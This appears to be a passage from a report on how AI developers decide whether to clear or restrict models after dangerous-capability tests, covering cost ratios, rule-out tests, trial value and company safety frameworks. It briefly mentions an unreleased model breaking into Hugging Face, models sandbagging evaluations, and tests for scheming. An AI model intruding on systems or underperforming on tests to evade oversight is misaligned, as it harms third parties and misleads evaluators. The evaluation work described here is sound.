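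A newer model has not been tested in a trial. Suppose the difference between its uplift and that of the mid-2025 models has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, which is typically a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The central prediction is still 1.4, but the combined standard deviation is √(0.32² + 0.5²) = 0.59, so the probability that the uplift exceeds 2 rises to about 27%. If better benchmark scores justified raising the central prediction to 1.7, the probability would be 39%.

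Whether 13% or 27% is acceptable depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If wrongly clearing a model costs R times as much as wrongly restricting it, and p is the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, then clearing it has an expected cost of Rp and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The developer should clear the model only if

p < 1 / (1 + R)

With R = 20, the cut-off is about 5%, so the developer can't clear either the mid-2025 models or the newer one. It could clear the mid-2025 models only if R were below about 6.4, and the newer one only if R were below about 2.6.

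Even if a huge trial had established that the older models' uplift was exactly 1.4, the discrepancy alone would leave a 24% chance that the newer model's uplift exceeds 2.

Only the interval in this example was measured. The discrepancy's standard deviation and the cost ratio are invented, as is the assumption that the newer model has the same central uplift. The threshold of 2 comes from Anthropic's protocol trials, where it applies to the scores of written protocols, not to success in a laboratory.

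OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of the consequences of both taking extra precautions and underestimating a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need, and that the company paused training for about two weeks. These measures are expensive, but a developer can recover from them. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

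For biology, SecureBio considers a wrong clearance "much, much" worse than a false alarm, so a ratio of 20 may be far too low. But at a very high ratio, such as R = 1,000, the cut-off is about 0.1%. An estimate of a probability that small depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, which can't be checked with a trial of 153 people.

### Failure on a necessary skill

A cheap test can sometimes clear a model without predicting its uplift. If causing a harm requires a skill that the model has to supply, a model without that skill isn't dangerous in that way. Failing a test of the skill is therefore evidence of safety, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because other obstacles may remain.

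Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Let ε be the probability that a dangerous model fails the test anyway, and h the probability that a harmless one does. After a failure, the probability of danger falls from p to

pε / (pε + (1 − p)h)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 27% as before and that half of all harmless models fail:

| Chance that a dangerous model fails | Probability of danger after failing | Probability of danger after passing |
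|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 42% |
| 10% | 7% | 40% |
| 20% | 13% | 37% |

With a cut-off of 5%, failing the cheap test clears a model only if ε, the chance that a dangerous model fails it, is below about 7%. A dangerous model can fail because the evaluators elicited it badly or because the tested skill wasn't necessary for the dangerous capability. SecureBio makes the first point when it says that rule-outs are "only as good as the elicitation behind them". If each of these has a 5% chance, ε is already almost 10%, which is too high for a failure to clear the model.

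Evaluators must separately justify the assumption that the skill is necessary. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack have several alternative routes, so failure on one route doesn't block the stage. The people using the model may also already have the skill. A model that can't troubleshoot an experiment may be unable to help a novice but still save an expert weeks of reading, so evaluators have to specify which users a rule-out covers.

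A low score on a skill that is only related to the harm is much weaker evidence. Apollo Research's precursor tests, for example, missed many models that scored high on its later tests of scheming.

A pass is even weaker evidence of danger when most harmless models pass too. If 90% of them do, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 27% to 29%. Many biology benchmarks now have this problem because models beat experts on them.

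Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked researchers in 2025 for tests that could "rule in" a serious risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model can cause serious harm. It wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. The model would have to identify the subtasks and chain them together without supervision. Such tests resemble a cyber range far more than a set of exam questions, so ruling a risk in will usually cost more than ruling it out.

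### The value of the next test

When cheap tests can't clear a model, the developer can restrict it or pay for more evidence. Open Philanthropy's call included using cheap results to decide when to run costly evaluations and to spot surprising results that deserve fuller testing. The standard rule in decision theory is that a test is worth running if its result could change the decision and the expected saving from better decisions exceeds the test's cost. No published study appears to have applied this rule to dangerous-capability tests.

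Take the cost of one wrongful restriction as the unit. Without further evidence, the better choice has an expected cost of

min(Rp, 1 − p)

and no test can be worth more than this. With R = 20, the limit is 0.2 if p is 1%, 0.95 if p is 5%, 0.73 if p is 27% and 0.05 if p is 95%. Full-scale tests are therefore potentially most valuable for models near the cut-off. A developer that saved its trials for models with about even odds of being dangerous would start testing too late.

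How much of this potential value a test delivers depends on how far it could move the probability. Suppose that the developer runs a trial of the newer model as precise as Active Site's. It could clear the model if the trial found an uplift below about 1.2, which has a 41% chance of happening. The alternatives do worse:

| Next step | Standard deviation left (log scale) | Chance of being able to clear the newer model |
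|---|---|---|
| Trial of the newer model, as precise as Active Site's | 0.28 | 41% |
| Trial of the newer model with a quarter as many people | 0.44 | 18% |
| Second trial of the mid-2025 models | 0.55 | under 1% |
| New benchmarks that explain half of the discrepancy's variance | 0.48 | 11% |
| More runs of the existing benchmarks | 0.59 | 0% |

A second trial of the old models would barely help with this decision because it addresses the wrong uncertainty. More runs of the existing benchmarks would not help at all because we assume in this example that their scores are already known.

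After allowing for the remaining risk of error, the full trial of the newer model is worth about a third of the cost of wrongly restricting it. At Active Site's cost of $1.9 million, the trial pays for itself if a wrongful restriction would cost more than about $6 million. This leaves out the cost of waiting eight weeks, which could exceed the cost of the trial. A trial with a quarter of the participants would cost more than a quarter as much, because most of a trial's costs are fixed.

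SecureBio estimates that the same $1.9 million could pay for several new benchmarks. But the developer would need paired results to know that the new benchmarks explain half of the discrepancy. Even if they explained all of it, the chance of clearing the model would be only 36%, because the noise in the original trial would remain.

A cheap test is a better purchase when it is good at ruling out danger. With the first row of numbers in the Bayes example, the newer model would have a 37% chance of failing the test and being cleared, which is almost as high as with the full trial, at a fraction of the cost. It makes sense to run such a test first and save the trial for models that pass. But if only 10% of harmless models fail the test, the newer model has an 8% chance of failing, and even a failure leaves a 7% probability of danger, which is above the cut-off. Cheap scores can also help when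 the question is how one model does across many tasks, because prediction-powered inference can combine them with expert grades to get more from the same grading budget.

A trial can also inform decisions about later models. Testing an older, weaker model alongside the newest one would hardly affect the current decision, but it would help estimate the scale factor for every later forecast. An unusual model, such as one with hacking scores far above what its general ability suggests, also deserves priority because its discrepancy is more uncertain.

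### Worst-case bounds

All these probabilities depend on a prior for the discrepancy that nobody can check properly with so few trials. Foucart and Hengartner (2024), in *Worst-Case Learning under a Multi-fidelity Model*, replace the prior with fixed limits. They use optimal recovery theory to work out how wrong a prediction could be in the worst case, without giving any probability of error.

The user has to specify in advance which functions the accurate function f_H might be, and which functions the gap f_H − f_L might be. For example, the user might assume that the gap never exceeds a certain size, or that it stays within a certain distance of some straight line. At a new input, the method gives the range of possible accurate results across all pairs of f_H and f_L that fit these assumptions and agree with the runs of both programs. The middle of that range is the prediction with the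 smallest worst-case error.

When the aim is to predict a single value, Foucart and Hengartner show that a weighted sum of the cheap and accurate results can achieve the best guarantee over all possible data. Suppose that the accurate function lies within ε₀ of some simple family of functions, such as straight lines, and the gap lies within ε₁ of another. The method chooses the weights that minimise

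ε₀ × (total size of the weights on accurate results) + (ε₀ + ε₁) × (total size of the weights on cheap results)

subject to conditions that make the prediction exact for functions in the simple families. Cheap results carry the larger penalty because they bring in the uncertainty about the gap as well.

These bounds would have helped in the altered version of Forrester and colleagues' example, in which the cheap function had a hidden error that vanished at all four paired inputs. The Gaussian process prediction at x = 0.7 was wrong by 6, with a narrow error range. If the user had first doubled the cheap results and then allowed the gap to deviate by up to 6 from a straight line, the worst-case range would have included the true value. With a limit of 1, it could have excluded the true value, as the Gaussian process did. The user can't determine the right limit from the four paired results,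 because data can sometimes rule out a limit, when no function that fits the data satisfies it, but can never confirm one.

For uplift, defensible limits would probably be too wide to clear any model. Suppose a developer could somehow guarantee that the newer model's uplift is within a factor of 1.5 of the older models'. Even if the trial's 95% interval were a hard limit, which it isn't, the newer model's uplift could range from 0.49 to 3.9. A developer who clears a model only when the whole range lies below the threshold also ignores the harm of wrongly restricting it.

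In hacking, a model's success rate on a whole attack can't exceed its success rate on a step the attack requires, given the same tools and number of tries. If a model fails such a step in all of 100 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 3% on that step, and therefore on any attack that requires it. This version of the rule-out argument doesn't need a prior probability of danger, but it still requires good elicitation and a step that really is necessary.

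### Proxies and thresholds in company safety plans

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its safety plan, has the most explicit link between cheap and costly tests. It defines "scalable evaluations" as automated tests of proxies. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. "Deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and testing by outside experts, provide further evidence on whether the cheap tests' results are right.

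Every model the plan covers takes the scalable evaluations before deployment, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. If a model may be sandbagging and better elicitation can't solve the problem, OpenAI suggests using "a conservative upper bound". But the plan gives no maximum probability of a wrong clearance and no ratio for weighing a wrong clearance against an unnecessary deep dive, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the indicative thresholds are.

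In August 2026, preliminary tests gave OpenAI enough evidence to justify restricting work with its model Astra before it was sure the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's plan has two levels, High and Critical, and a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, which *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

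Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because, according to Constantin, it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI has a separate plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal limits on training compute.

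Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave more to judgement. Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' plans in July 2026. In version 3.2 of Anthropic's plan, from April 2026, the biological thresholds describe what a model could help people do. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed them, and instead asks for "a compelling argument" that the risk has not significantly increased. It has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, refers to uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale", but gives no number.

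Anterola and colleagues tried to turn this language into common numerical thresholds. They started from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks per year multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. For hacking, they found enough evidence to set a rough minimum threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. A model would reach it by completing AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones" at all, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and fixed tools. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold in April 2026, but only OpenAI had a cyber threshold that its model could trigger.

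Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, because they wanted to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so their rule is the same as "at least one completion". The chance of meeting it therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all of ten runs 35% of the time, but all of thirty runs only 4% of the time.

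The researchers' estimate of harm in dollars is much less certain than the range results. It starts from a global cost of cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and most of the other inputs are their own guesses. They therefore justify the minimum by pointing to the change from no completions to some, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They also propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened networks. Those levels matter more now that the Astra models have solved Zero Energy.

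For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to set any numerical threshold. No existing test combines coverage of the whole path to an attack, room for stronger models to score higher, and validation across companies. Sophisticated biological attacks are also too rare for anyone to check a model of the risk against real outcomes, which is possible for hacking.

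They do describe what a biological threshold might look like once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage of an attack. It would take effect if uplift exceeded a preset level, for example 2, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The uplift would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back, such as physical work and hands-on skill, because models already help a great deal with planning and information. Under this rule, a model would be restricted if the probability of exceeding the preset level was above 10%. That cut-off is right if wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting one. In the laboratory example, the 13% for the mid-2025 models and the 27% for the newer one would both exceed it. But the trial covered only part of the path to an attack, so its interval can't provide the estimates needed for such a threshold.
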